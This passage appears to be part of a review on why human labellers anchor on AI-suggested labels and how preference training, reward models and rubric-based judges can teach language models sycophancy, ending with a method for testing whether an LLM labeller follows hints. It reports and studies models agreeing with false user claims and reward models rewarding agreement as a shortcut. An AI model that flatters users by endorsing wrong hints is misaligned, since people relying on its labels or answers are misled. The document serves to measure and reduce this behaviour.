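In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), Jacob Beck, Eckman and colleagues examined which reviewers accept wrong suggestions, and under what conditions. They asked 2,784 crowdworkers in the United States to check greenhouse gas figures against tables from company reports. Each screen showed a table and a question such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI. Is this correct?" The researchers, not an AI, had written the suggestions, which let them choose which were wrong and how.

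The researchers varied three things. Some participants had to enter the correct value whenever they rejected a suggestion, while others only had to reject it. The first three suggestions were either all correct or all wrong. Half of the participants could win a bonus for being among the most accurate 10%. The researchers then measured performance on seven further tables, four of which had wrong suggestions.

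Participants who had to enter a correct value for each suggestion they rejected accepted more suggestions, both wrong and correct. Their overall accuracy was slightly higher (68% against 66%), but the difference disappeared when the researchers controlled for participants' characteristics. If a support tool makes reviewers write a justification before raising a ticket to "urgent" but lets them accept "not urgent" with one click, they will probably miss more emergencies, which is usually the more serious mistake, even if the total number of errors stays the same.

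Neither the bonus nor the accuracy of the first three suggestions made a meaningful difference. Somewhat surprisingly, three wrong suggestions in a row didn't make participants more suspicious, perhaps because they judged each table separately.

Their attitude to AI mattered more. About 1,200 of the participants had completed a survey on AI and automation a week earlier. Those with more favourable views accepted more of the wrong suggestions and were less accurate. Sceptics caught more errors but also rejected more correct suggestions. This is a correlation, and people who distrust AI may differ in other ways, but it persisted after the researchers controlled for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent on the task. Participants who had not taken the survey performed much like those who favoured AI.

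Participants caught 82% of the wrong suggestions in which a digit had changed and about 77% of those that gave a figure for the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% when they had to apply one of the written rules to see that a figure didn't count. The wrong label in the export ticket resembles this last kind of error, because it looks plausible until the reviewer applies the rule about workarounds.

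The experiment had no group that labelled without suggestions, and people might have made many of the same mistakes on their own, especially where the rules were difficult. These percentages therefore measure how often people kept wrong suggestions, not how many errors the suggestions caused.

### Studies that found little bias

Several studies of trained or specialist labellers found more favourable results. Schulz, Meyer and colleagues (2019), in *Analysis of Automatic Annotation Suggestions for Hard Discourse-Level Tasks in Expert Domains*, found that suggestions made experts faster and more accurate at marking the steps of reasoning in texts about diagnosis, without introducing noteworthy bias. Mikulová, Straka and colleagues (2023), in *Quality and Efficiency of Manual Annotation*, studied grammatical analysis, as Berzak and colleagues had. They found that correcting the output of a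 very accurate parser was faster and more consistent than working from scratch, with no loss of quality. *The OpenDeID corpus for patient de-identification* reports a similar result for finding names and other identifying details in pathology reports, but says that a worse tool might lower quality.

Suggested labels can also help novices. Tilman Beck and colleagues asked 21 students to sort German tweets by their attitude to pandemic measures: supportive, opposed, neutral or unrelated. Seven students saw no suggestions, and seven saw suggestions from a model trained on 200 tweets labelled by experts. On 60 tweets with known answers, the students without suggestions got 71% right and those with them got 91%. A third group got 83% with suggestions from a model that, in the second half of the study, adapted to each student's own labels.

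However, the 60 test tweets came from the same 200 that the researchers had used to develop the model, and its suggestions for them were 97% correct. A student who accepted every suggestion would have scored above the group's average. The test therefore shows that people gain from good suggestions, but provides almost no evidence about whether they resist bad ones. The students' work as a whole is better evidence of independence, because they rejected more than a quarter of the suggestions. They often corrected labels that the model had based on a single word, such as when it classed a tweet about Naomi Campbell's protective suit as a comment on government measures.

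These results are compatible with anchoring. Suppose a labeller gets 10% of tickets wrong when working alone. When shown a model's suggestions, the labeller keeps all the correct ones, accepts half of the wrong ones and corrects the rest. If 95% of the suggestions are correct, only 2.5% of the final labels will be wrong, so pre-annotation improves the labels even though the labeller is heavily anchored. If 70% are correct, 15% of the final labels will be wrong. Pre-annotation makes no difference to the error rate when 80% of the suggestions are correct.

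The quality of the suggestions probably explains much of the difference between the studies. Mikulová and colleagues used a high-accuracy parser. Berzak and colleagues' parsers were trained on a different kind of text and matched the students' analyses on only 82% of words, well below the 95% agreement between the students' reviewers and annotators.

Expertise should also help, because experts are better at noticing wrong suggestions. Tilman Beck and colleagues cite several earlier studies in which experts showed no measurable bias. But Berzak and colleagues' students had months of practice and still followed the parsers' suggestions. Practice also can't help when the guidelines neither support nor rule out the suggested label.

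Suggestions for subjective labels are hard to check. A reviewer can check a patient's name against the text, but nothing in a conversation settles exactly how much worry counts as "concerned". In *ChatGPT, why can't anyone afford a house?*, Francis, Leuzinger and colleagues (2026) had people rate the level of concern in social media comments about housing, among other things. The same people labelled one set of comments unaided and another with suggestions from a language model. With suggestions, they agreed with one another much more, and the distribution of their labels changed significantly. The model's own labels showed no similar change between the two sets, so the comments themselves are unlikely to be the reason. Urgency is easier to check than concern but harder than a name. A reviewer can check whether the customer's work has stopped, but the text often doesn't settle whether the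 label should be "today" or "this week".

Some of the disagreement between studies also comes from what they measured. Many researchers judge quality by how often labellers agree, but Jacob Beck and colleagues point out that labellers who follow the same suggestions will agree even when the suggestions are wrong. Tilman Beck and colleagues list a 2010 study by Fort and Sagot among those that found no clear bias, while Jacob Beck and colleagues read it as showing that errors are more systematic with pre-annotation and more random when labellers start from scratch. Systematic errors, like sycophantic ones, won't cancel out when the labels are counted.

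Two recent papers compared human labelling with and without a model's suggested labels. *More Than Sum of Its Parts* (2026) had its annotators label 500 new items for hate speech without the model's labels and explanations. Agreement was 0.57, against 0.59 with them (on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance), and the researchers concluded that the hints had a negligible effect. In *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025), two people judged which emotions a text might evoke. Hiding the model's labels lowered agreement slightly and made the work take about 50% longer, so the researchers went back to showing them.

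Neither comparison rules out a shift towards the model's labels. If a hint moves two labellers from "today" to "this week", they agree as much as they did before. The stable agreement is mildly reassuring, because labellers who relied heavily on the suggestions would normally agree more. Schroeder and colleagues tested for a shift directly by comparing how often people chose the model's label when they could see it and when they couldn't.

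### An inbox owner reviews urgency labels

*Measure Before You Train* (Lucca, 2026) provides a case involving urgency labels. It evaluates software that sorts one person's email, in Italian and English. "High" urgency means the owner must act within about 48 hours or has an appointment that day. "Medium" means the email needs action or careful reading but has no near deadline, and "low" means it needs no action.

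The labels stored in the software could not serve as an answer key, because the software itself had assigned them, largely by looking for words such as "urgent", "asap" and "deadline". When Lucca later compared them with reviewed labels for 231 emails, 68% were correct, slightly below the 70% that labelling every email "low" would have scored.

To create better labels, Lucca had two models propose a type and an urgency for each email, and the owner confirmed or corrected the proposals in a spreadsheet. The spreadsheet left out the software's stored label, which removed one hint, but showed both models' proposals. In the first round, the owner left 104 of 115 urgency labels (90%) unchanged.

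A survival rate of 90% is not, by itself, good evidence that the proposals were accurate. It is the apparent accuracy in the formula above, and many combinations of accuracy and anchoring produce the same value. The table assumes that the owner never changed a correct proposal.

| Proposals that were correct | Wrong proposals that the owner accepted | Proposals that survived |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | None | 90% |
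| 75% | 60% | 90% |
| 50% | 80% | 90% |

The first row describes excellent proposals and an independent reviewer, and the last describes poor proposals and a reviewer who accepts most of them. The survival rate alone can't determine both the quality of the proposals and the independence of the reviewer. Lucca acknowledges that the reviewed labels may reflect anchoring as much as agreement.

Two other people therefore labelled 60 of the emails blind, seeing only the sender, subject, date and text. The table gives their agreement with the owner's final labels and with each other as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement.

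| Label | First blind annotator and owner | Second blind annotator and owner | The two blind annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of message | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| Urgency | 0.63 | 0.44 | 0.66 |
| Needs a reply | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.35 |

Two people who had never seen the proposed labels gave nearly the same message types as the owner, which would have been unlikely if the owner had merely been approving bad suggestions. The evidence for the urgency labels is less clear. The owner rated 43 of the 60 emails low, the first blind annotator 41 and the second only 32. Based on these counts and the kappas, the first annotator agreed with the owner on the urgency of roughly 81% to 84% of the emails, and the second on 65% to 73%.

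Both figures are lower than the 90% of proposals that the owner kept. Anchoring could explain this, but so could the owner's greater knowledge, since an email that looks routine to a stranger may be urgent to someone who knows the sender and the project. The labels for "needs a reply" suggest that the effect of knowing more can be large. In the first round, the models proposed only type and urgency, so the owner had no suggestion to follow on replies, yet the blind annotators disagreed with the owner most on this label. The owner thought 18 of the 60 emails needed a reply, and each annotator thought 5 did.

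The sample is also small. The 95% interval for agreement with the owner on urgency runs from 0.44 to 0.81 for the first annotator and from 0.25 to 0.62 for the second, so it isn't certain that the second agreed less. Blind labels from other people can show that a label is reproducible, as they did for message type, but when they disagree with the reviewed labels, the cause could be anchoring, private knowledge or an unclear definition. To tell these apart, the owner would have to label some emails without seeing proposals, so that the only difference was the hint.

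The choice of answer key also affected which system scored best. Lucca trained a simple word-counting classifier on the reviewed labels, and it had the highest accuracy on urgency, 74%. When Lucca scored the systems against either blind annotator instead, the classifier no longer ranked first. Lucca attributes this to the classifier having learned the owner's personal conventions, which is desirable in software that serves one person. But a classifier trained on reviewed labels would also learn any biases of the proposing models that the owner had not corrected. In a later round of 491 emails, the reviewer saw this classifier's own proposal first, and Lucca treats its larger lead on the combined data as an upper bound.

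## How preference data that rewards agreement teaches a model to agree

Companies can train their next model on the responses that people approved. Suppose the software company keeps the manager's request about the export button and two replies from its model. One reply confirms that the message is urgent, and the other says it is not, because the old export page still works. A rater finds the first more helpful and clicks on it, which creates a preference pair.

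Developers train a reward model on thousands of these pairs, then use its scores to train the language model. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). One click barely affects the result, but a slight, consistent bias across many clicks can change it substantially.

### From choices to scores

Most reward models rest on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952. It gives each response a score, r, and assumes that the chance of a rater preferring response A to response B depends only on the difference between their scores:

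P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Equal scores give a 50% chance, and a lead of 1 gives 73%. If p is the share of raters who prefer A, solving for the difference gives

r_A − r_B = ln(p / (1 − p))

The reply that confirms the manager's suspicion scores ln(0.6 / 0.4) ≈ 0.41 higher than the correction if 60% of raters prefer it, and 0.41 lower if only 40% do.

A reward model can learn to reward agreement only from pairs in which one response agrees with the requester and the other corrects them. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) call these mixed pairs in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. Suppose that a response's score is the quality of its writing plus a bonus for agreeing. If both responses give the label the requester suggested, "urgent", both receive the bonus and it cancels out of the difference between their scores. If neither agrees, neither receives the bonus, so the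 difference again depends only on the writing. A company could therefore collect 10,000 comparisons between responses that both agree and learn only which wording people like.

### How training magnifies a small preference

Training on these scores also penalises the language model for drifting away from the model it started as. The penalty stops it from exploiting the reward model's flaws with strange text. A smaller penalty strength, b, lets the model drift further.

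Consider a prompt with a false hint and just two possible responses, agreeing or correcting. Let x₀ be the probability that the original model agrees, x the probability after training, and g the reward gap in favour of agreeing. Training looks for the x that maximises

g·x − b·[x ln(x / x₀) + (1 − x) ln((1 − x) / (1 − x₀))]

The part in brackets is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. Setting the derivative to zero gives

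ln(x / (1 − x)) = ln(x₀ / (1 − x₀)) + g / b

so training multiplies the odds of agreeing by e^(g/b).

Take an invented model that agrees with false hints 20% of the time, which is odds of 1 to 4.

| Raters who prefer agreement | Penalty strength b | Odds of agreeing multiplied by | Agreement after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.5 | 2.25 | 36% |
| 60% | 0.1 | 58 | 94% |
| 40% | 0.5 | 0.44 | 10% |

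In the second row, a 60% majority among the raters produced a model that agrees 94% of the time. The model gets more reward by taking the majority's side nearly every time, and the weak penalty hardly discourages it. The third row shows that the same procedure reduces sycophancy when most raters prefer the correction.

The effect also depends on how often the original model agreed with false hints. If it did so only 1% of the time, the same 60% majority would raise that to 2% at b = 0.5 and to 37% at b = 0.1. Shapira and colleagues make the general point that there is little to amplify when a model is confident of its answer whatever the user believes. This may partly explain why hints influence clear tickets less than borderline ones.

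The calculation assumes that the raters' preference is the same for every prompt, that all agreeing responses score alike and all corrections score alike, that the reward model recovers p exactly, and that training reaches its optimum. None of these assumptions holds in practice. For example, reward models learn from limited data, and developers often stop training early. The values of b mean little by themselves, because only the ratio of g to b affects the result. The percentages illustrate how much training can change a model's behaviour, but they don't forecast what a real model will do.

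### When some responses score much higher than others

Shapira and colleagues drop the assumption that all agreeing responses score alike. Let A be 1 if a response agrees with the false claim and 0 if it corrects it. In the notation used here (their β is 1/b), training changes the probability of agreeing by

Cov(A, e^(r/b)) / Z

where the covariance is taken over the original model's responses and Z is the average of e^(r/b) over the same responses. Agreement therefore rises exactly when e^(r/b) is higher on average among agreeing responses than among corrections. If the penalty is strong, this reduces to comparing the two average scores. If it is weak, the exponential gives the few highest-scoring responses most of the influence.

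Suppose every agreeing response scores 1, while nine in ten corrections score 0 and the tenth scores 3 because it explains the rule about workarounds so well. The average correction scores 0.3, so light training (b = 2) raises agreement from 20% to 23%. Heavier training (b = 0.5) strongly favours the excellent corrections, and agreement falls to 4%. A few unusually persuasive confirmations could have the opposite effect.

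Agreement can also win most comparisons and still have the lower average score. Suppose nine in ten confirmations each have a 60% chance of beating a correction, while the tenth contains an obvious blunder and has only a 1% chance. Confirmations then win 54% of the comparisons. But the average score gap is 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60, or about −0.09, so light training would make the model agree slightly less. A team that only counted how often agreement won would wrongly predict that the model would agree more.

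The paper also derives a correction to the reward. Developers would subtract a fixed amount, λ, whenever a response agrees with a false claim. The smallest amount that prevents training from increasing agreement is

λ = max(0, b ln(M₁ / M₀))

where M₁ is the average of e^(r/b) among agreeing responses and M₀ is the average among corrections. In the two-response case, λ equals the reward gap, so subtracting 0.41 would keep the invented model at 20%. It would not remove the agreement that was there before training. Shapira and colleagues prove that this correction changes the outcome of training as little as possible, but they did not train a model with it.

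To apply the penalty, developers need to detect agreement and know which claims are false. Detecting agreement is difficult in conversation, where a response can endorse a view through tone or selective emphasis, but easy in labelling, where a program can compare the model's label with the hint. Identifying false hints is harder, because someone has to work out which label each text supports.

Raters might prefer agreement with a false claim because it seems more supportive, or because they believe the claim themselves. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that if shared belief explains much of this preference, the bias should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the responses. This happens when a support tool has a thumbs-up button, because the manager who suspects that the ticket is urgent also rates the reply.

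### When agreeing is usually right

A reward model can also learn to favour agreement from raters who never make a mistake. Suppose the company has 100 mixed pairs, and the manager's hint is right in 80 of them. The raters always choose the supported label, so the agreeing response wins 80 comparisons. If the reward model can't tell from a ticket whether the hint is right, it will best predict the raters' choices by scoring agreement ln(80 / 20) ≈ 1.39 higher. At b = 0.5, that gap multiplies the odds of agreeing by 16. On tickets like these, a model that agreed with false hints 20% of the time before training would agree with them 80% of the time afterwards.

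A reward model that can interpret the tickets needs this shortcut less, so the shortcut probably does the most damage on borderline tickets. The shortcut also fails when a new manager's hints are less reliable than those in the training data.

In a small demonstration, *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) trained Gemma 2B Instruct on greatest common divisor problems in which the user proposed a solution that was always correct. The model learned to confirm wrong solutions as well. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) reuses a version of this data and describes the same result. In both cases, the model learned by imitating example replies, not from preference pairs. The experiments show that a model can learn the shortcut of agreeing with the user from data with no wrong answers, but they don't show how often reward models learn it.

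Other researchers have deliberately planted a shortcut in preference data. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) ties the phrase "Yes, you are right" to correct answers. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) adds an agreeing opening to preferred responses with 80% probability and to rejected ones with 20%. If the additions are independent, the opening appears only in the preferred response in 64% of pairs and only in the rejected one in 4%. So when just one response has the opening, that response is the preferred one 16 times out of 17, although the opening adds nothing to the answer. Both papers report that their redesigned reward models depended on the phrase less than standard ones did.

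*Selective Tie Learning* (2026) cites a more general analysis that traces such shortcuts to "mean spurious bias" and "core–spurious correlation". The first seems to correspond to raters who favour agreement for its own sake, and the second to agreement that happens to accompany correct answers, so better raters would fix only the first.

### What human raters have rewarded

The preference data that researchers have examined for sycophancy comes mostly from open-ended conversation, where raters also respond to tone, length and detail. None of the datasets consists of classification requests with a hint, so applying the findings to urgency labels is an inference.

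Sharma and colleagues analysed 15,000 pairs of responses from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, a public dataset from Anthropic. GPT-4 compared the two responses in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more assertive or closer to the user's beliefs. A statistical model used these features to predict which response the rater had preferred. It was right 71.3% of the time on pairs it had not seen, about as often as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

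Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the strongest. No single feature changed a response's probability of winning by more than about 6 percentage points. If a feature raises that probability from 50% to 56%, the formula above implies that training at b = 0.5 would raise agreement from 20% to 29%. But raters also favoured truthful responses, so when a response agrees with a false hint, the penalty for being untrue partly offsets the gain from matching the user's belief.

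A further experiment tested that conflict directly, using 266 common misconceptions. Claude 2's reward model preferred a persuasive response that endorsed the misconception to a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually preferred a correction that explained the user's mistake, but for the hardest misconceptions it chose the false response 45% of the time. Crowdworkers also tended to prefer the explained corrections, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The researchers made the test deliberately hard by picking each false response from 4,096 attempts. Even so, the result for bare corrections is a concern for labelling, where the correct response is often just a label such as "not urgent", with no explanation.

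The Meta study *From Preference Data to Personalization* covered HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment. Chatbot Arena collects votes from members of the public who compare models' answers, and Community Alignment has annotators from five countries. A language model scored how far each response agreed with the user's claim and judged whether the claim was valid. The table gives the share of comparisons in which people preferred the more agreeable response, minus the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one, in percentage points.

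| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claim | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Valid claim about the user's own actions or work | +15.1 | +11.5 | +3.1 |
| Contested moral or interpersonal claim | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claim | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

The study describes the overall margins as weak, and they are often largest where agreement is appropriate. They look small partly because both responses were equally agreeable in many comparisons, and these ties have no effect on the reward for agreement. In the remaining comparisons, the more agreeable response won 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena and 52% of the time in Community Alignment. The 59% is close to the 60% in the worked case, which was enough to make a large difference when the penalty was weak. The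 two figures aren't directly comparable, however, because the 59% includes valid claims, where the agreeable response should win.

The +23.4 for invalid moral claims in Chatbot Arena is the clearest sign of raters rewarding the wrong kind of agreement. It may come from a small sample, since the study included any category with more than 100 comparisons. Chatbot Arena's voters judge answers to prompts they wrote themselves, so the result fits Shapira and colleagues' conjecture, but it doesn't test it because the datasets also differ in their topics, models and instructions. In Chatbot Arena, the margin rose from 7.8 points for low-stakes claims to 16.3 for high-stakes claims, but in HH-RLHF it fell from 12.5 to 2.9, so these datasets don't show whether raters would be more or less tolerant of agreement when a ticket might be an emergency.

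The valid factual claims in the table also fit the idea that agreement is a shortcut. In the study's interpretation, a dataset can reward agreement for good reasons and still teach a model to associate agreement with reward in general.

### What reward models have learned

Scoring prepared responses shows more directly what a reward model would encourage. Shapira and colleagues took factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged a right one. For each question, they had a language model write 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored the responses with public reward models. On roughly 30% to 40% of the questions, the agreeing responses had the higher average score. The model wrote the two groups under different instructions, so some of the difference in scores may reflect style, such as a more encouraging tone.

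They then tested whether these scores predicted behaviour. A different model wrote several responses to each question, and a reward model picked the best. Picking from more responses increased sycophancy on questions where agreement had scored higher and reduced it on the others, as the theory predicts. The model was also more sycophantic after full reinforcement learning than before it.

When Sharma and colleagues used the Claude 2 reward model to pick the best of up to 32 responses, the selected responses adopted suggested answers less often and repeated fewer of the user's mistakes. But some kinds of sycophancy increased during Claude 2's actual training. The reward model had learned to reward truth as well as agreement, and the balance between them depended on the task and the training method.

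In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on general knowledge, reasoning and maths questions. They kept only the questions on which a reward model scored the correct answer highest, then added a suggested answer to the user's message. The table shows how often each reward model followed the suggestion.

| Reward model | Wrong suggestion | Right suggestion |
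|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 24% | 96% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 31% | 89% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43% | 84% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58% | 99.6% |
| DeBERTa | 63% | 60% |

The column for wrong suggestions shows something close to a harmful flip rate for the reward model. Skywork-Llama-8B followed nearly a third of the wrong suggestions, even though it topped a leading benchmark for reward models at the time. The figure for DeBERTa, an older model, probably overstates its sycophancy. DeBERTa agreed with only 60% of the right suggestions on questions it had already answered correctly, so the extra text may have confused it.

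Fein and colleagues then tried to remove the bias without retraining. They averaged a reward model's internal values over responses with a given bias and over matching responses without it, took the difference as the direction of the bias, and removed that direction from the model's calculations. This reduced biases related to length, expressions of uncertainty and answer order. It failed for sycophancy because they couldn't reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without also losing agreement with right ones or causing other problems. This result would be expected if the reward models had learned agreement as a shortcut for being right, since both kinds of agreement would then depend on the same internal signal.

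### When a model does the rating

Developers increasingly replace human raters with a language model that follows a written rubric, and the preference for agreement can come from that rubric. The Meta researchers started with 3,602 values that models express in conversation and picked 20 that seemed likely to favour sycophancy, including supportiveness and social harmony. Claude Opus wrote two rubrics for each value, one that emphasised it and one that prioritised its opposite. The request for rubrics didn't mention sycophancy, but the one emphasising social harmony included an instruction to reward responses that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

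They trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, separately on each rubric. For every prompt, the model wrote several responses, a judge scored them using the rubric, and training made the higher-scoring ones more likely. After 1,000 steps, models trained on the emphasising rubrics agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of tests, compared with 36.9% for those trained on the opposite rubrics, a difference of 2.95 points. Training on a neutral rubric gave 37.9%. The difference was positive for all 20 values and largest for supportiveness, at 6 points.

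Three points is a modest effect given that the values were chosen to produce an effect, and 20 other values picked at random had effects in both directions. But the difference grew from 0.3 points at step 10 to 1.7 at step 500, and it was still growing when training stopped. A support company that asks a judge to reward "supportive" replies to managers could therefore unintentionally teach its labeller to confirm the managers' suspicions.

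### How much of the habit comes from preference data

Preference training added little to the sycophancy of three models studied in *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026), which suggests that preference data was not the main cause in those models. The study ran three sycophancy tests on SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. Before preference training, developers usually train a model to imitate example responses, a stage called supervised fine-tuning. After supervised fine-tuning, every model already had at least 92% of the sycophancy score it would have after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine combinations of model and test, by 4.2 points on average.

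This is good evidence that preference data isn't the only cause, but it could still be the original source. Other language models that had already gone through preference training wrote many of the example responses used in supervised fine-tuning. Those responses could have passed on a habit of agreeing that the models learned from their own raters. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and could not rule it out.

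*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) found a larger rise in sycophancy after preference training in OLMo 3 than Yang and colleagues did. When challenged on a correct multiple-choice answer, the model switched to a wrong one 12% of the time before this training and 32% after it. In Yang and colleagues' test, the rate rose only from 60.5% to 63.8%. That test used open-ended maths and medical questions and increasingly elaborate rebuttals, so the model was already giving in most of the time and had less room to get worse. Both groups found that sycophancy fell slightly after preference training in Tülu 3.

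Neither account above easily explains the increase in OLMo 3. In the preference data, when exactly one response in a pair endorsed a user's false premise, that response won only 10.6% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, training on these pairs should have strongly discouraged sycophancy. Agreement also wasn't a useful shortcut for predicting which response was preferred, because the preferred and rejected responses agreed with users about equally often (5.9% and 6.4%).

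Blank and colleagues traced most of the increase to the models that had written the responses. For about half the pairs, OLMo 3's developers had a large model, Qwen3-32B, write every preferred response and a small one, Qwen3-0.6B, write every rejected response. The large model was 22.5 times as sycophantic as the small one. Training on these pairs seems to have pushed OLMo 3 towards whatever distinguishes the large model from the small one, including behaviour that hardly appears in the responses. When the researchers swapped the preferred and rejected responses, the trained model gave in 0.6% of the time, compared with 35% with the original order. Across 15 pairs of writing models, the ratio of their sycophancy rates accounted for about three quarters of the variation in the trained models' rates.

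Removing up to 60,000 suspicious pairs did not help. A company that builds preference pairs for its labeller in this way could therefore check every pair, find no agreement with a false hint, and still train a more sycophantic model. The experiments used models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and challenges made after the model had answered, so the effect may differ for larger models or for hints in the original request.

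Earlier findings also conflict. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) notes that Perez and colleagues found sycophancy in models that had only been through pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text, but that a later test of OpenAI's pretrained models did not reproduce the result.

Learning to please the user also can't explain every case of following a hint. When Shapira, Cheng and Orgad had a user and an outside source support different wrong answers, models chose the outside source's answer more often. Training on preference data that no longer rewarded agreement with users might therefore make a labeller defer less to the manager but leave it just as likely to copy an old label from the ticket's priority field.

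## How to measure whether hints are changing labels

A company can check whether its labeller follows hints even if it doesn't know how the habit arose. The most direct way is a paired test, in which the labeller sees the same messages with and without the hint. Because the messages are the same, a difference between the two sets of labels can't be due to one batch being easier.

### Running a paired test

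The support company could test its model in six steps:

1. Draw a random sample of messages and have two people label them blind, using only the text and the written guidelines. A third person settles disagreements. The results are the reference labels.
2. Run each message with the neutral prompt, "Which label applies, urgent or not urgent?"
3. Run it again with "I suspect this is urgent" in front of that question, and once more with "I suspect this is not urgent".
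4. Run it with an irrelevant note of about the same length, such as "This came through the web form".
5. Repeat the neutral prompt at the same settings to measure the noise floor.
6. Compare the labels message by message.

Every run needs a new conversation, or the model's earlier answer becomes another hint. Testing both hints shows whether the labels follow the manager or just shift towards "urgent" whenever the prompt gets longer. Adding the irrelevant note also tests the effect of extra text.

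Small differences between prompts can distort a comparison of hints. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Gupta, Jindal and colleagues, 2026) audited SycEval, a benchmark that compares objections raised before a model answers with objections raised afterwards. At the benchmark's two mildest levels, only the early objections named a particular answer. Naming an answer raised the share of responses that followed the user by 14 to 49.5 percentage points. When both kinds of objection named an answer, the difference between early and late objections reversed in three of five tests. Moving a formatting instruction from the objection to the question also made one small model give in 19 points more often and another 8 points less often. The company's two prompts should therefore differ only in the label the hint names.

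The hint should also match what managers write. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (Huang and Zhang, 2026) tested eleven frontier models, which gave verdicts on 240 short moral scenarios and then read one line from the user. The control was the same conversation without that line. GPT-5 mini changed its verdict 38 percentage points more often than in the control when the user was fairly confident of the opposite verdict, but 5 points more often when the user mildly disputed the answer without offering another. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the increases were 13 and 22 points. Across ten of the models, susceptibility to one kind of line was almost unrelated to susceptibility to the other, so a test that uses "Are you sure?" is a poor substitute for one that includes the label a manager suspects.

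The models' rankings agreed more closely when the models had to answer yes or no, but the user's line also often pushed them towards the word "no". Asking for one of two labels avoids that problem.

### A worked case with 400 messages

Suppose the company tests 400 messages, of which 100 are urgent according to the reference labels. The results are invented.

| Prompt | Urgent messages found (of 100) | Others labelled urgent (of 300) | Accuracy | Share labelled urgent |
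|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 80 | 30 | 87.5% | 27.5% |
| "I suspect this is urgent" | 88 | 57 | 82.75% | 36.25% |
| "I suspect this is not urgent" | 70 | 18 | 88% | 22% |

For simplicity, we assume that each hint only moves labels towards the one it names. The hint "I suspect this is urgent" then adds 27 false alarms and corrects the labels of 8 urgent messages that the model had missed.

The hint can't change a label that already matches it, so the flip rates should cover only the messages where the neutral label and the hint differ:

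harmful flip rate = labels that go from right to wrong / right labels that differ from the hint = 27 / 270 = 10%

helpful flip rate = labels that go from wrong to right / wrong labels that differ from the hint = 8 / 20 = 40%

If the company also counted the 80 urgent messages that the model had already found, the harmful flip rate would be 27 / 350, or 7.7%. Either denominator is defensible, but a report has to state which one it uses. Kapetanovic et al. and Brown et al. always showed a hint that contradicted the relevant label, so the 10% rate is the one to compare with theirs.

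The other two measures cover all 400 messages:

change in accuracy = (helpful flips − harmful flips) / all messages = (8 − 27) / 400 = −4.75 points

change in label frequency = (labels that become urgent − labels that stop being urgent) / all messages = (35 − 0) / 400 = +8.75 points

The helpful flip rate is four times the harmful one, yet accuracy falls, because far more labels were right to begin with.

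Accuracy alone is not enough to judge a hint's effect. When the prompt says the manager suspects that messages are not urgent, there are 12 fewer false alarms but 10 more missed urgent messages, so accuracy rises by half a point. If a missed urgent message does as much harm as ten false alarms, the total harm, measured in false alarms, rises from 230 with the neutral prompt to 318 with this hint. When the manager instead suspects urgency, the harm falls to 177, even though accuracy also falls.

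*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) combines the effects of both hints in one number, the "answer hint gap", which is a model's accuracy after right suggestions minus its accuracy after wrong ones. With correct hints, the company's model gets 88 urgent messages and 282 others right, or 92.5%. With incorrect hints, it gets 70 and 243 right, or 78.25%. The gap is 14.25 percentage points, and it would be zero for a labeller that ignored the manager.

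### Subtracting the noise

Suppose the repeated neutral run changes 5 of the 270 correct "not urgent" labels. The noise floor for these messages is then about 2%, so roughly 22 of the 27 harmful flips are due to the hint. The 20 missed urgent messages need a separate noise floor, which is probably higher because they are harder for the model to label. If 4 of them change on a rerun, half the apparent benefit of the hint is noise.

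Noise floors vary too much to reuse one from another system. In *Instability Floors*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) ran 16 invented medical cases repeatedly through six models without changing anything. Two runs of the same case led to different decisions between 2.5% and 23.7% of the time, depending on the model. For the main model, the rate was 2% for moving a patient to intensive care and 18% for urging caution with controlled drugs. The prompt gave no criteria for the decision about caution, so a high floor can be a sign of an undefined label. Setting the temperature to zero, which is supposed to make a model always pick its most likely output, eliminated the differences between runs in three of four models running on the researchers' own computer. Decisions from a model on a commercial service still varied between runs at that setting.

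Testing at temperature zero can also hide an effect. If a model switches to the hinted label 20% of the time, its most likely answer is still the original label, and Gupta and colleagues point out that a test that records only that answer would show no effect. They drew 20 answers for each item instead. The company should test at the temperature it uses in practice, so that the results reflect the labels it will get.

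It is tempting to count every changed label and compare the total with the noise floor, but Bellibatlu and colleagues show that this comparison can miss a real effect. Take a borderline message that the model labels urgent half the time without a hint and 60% of the time with one. Two neutral runs disagree 50% of the time. A neutral run and a hinted run also disagree 50% of the time:

0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.5

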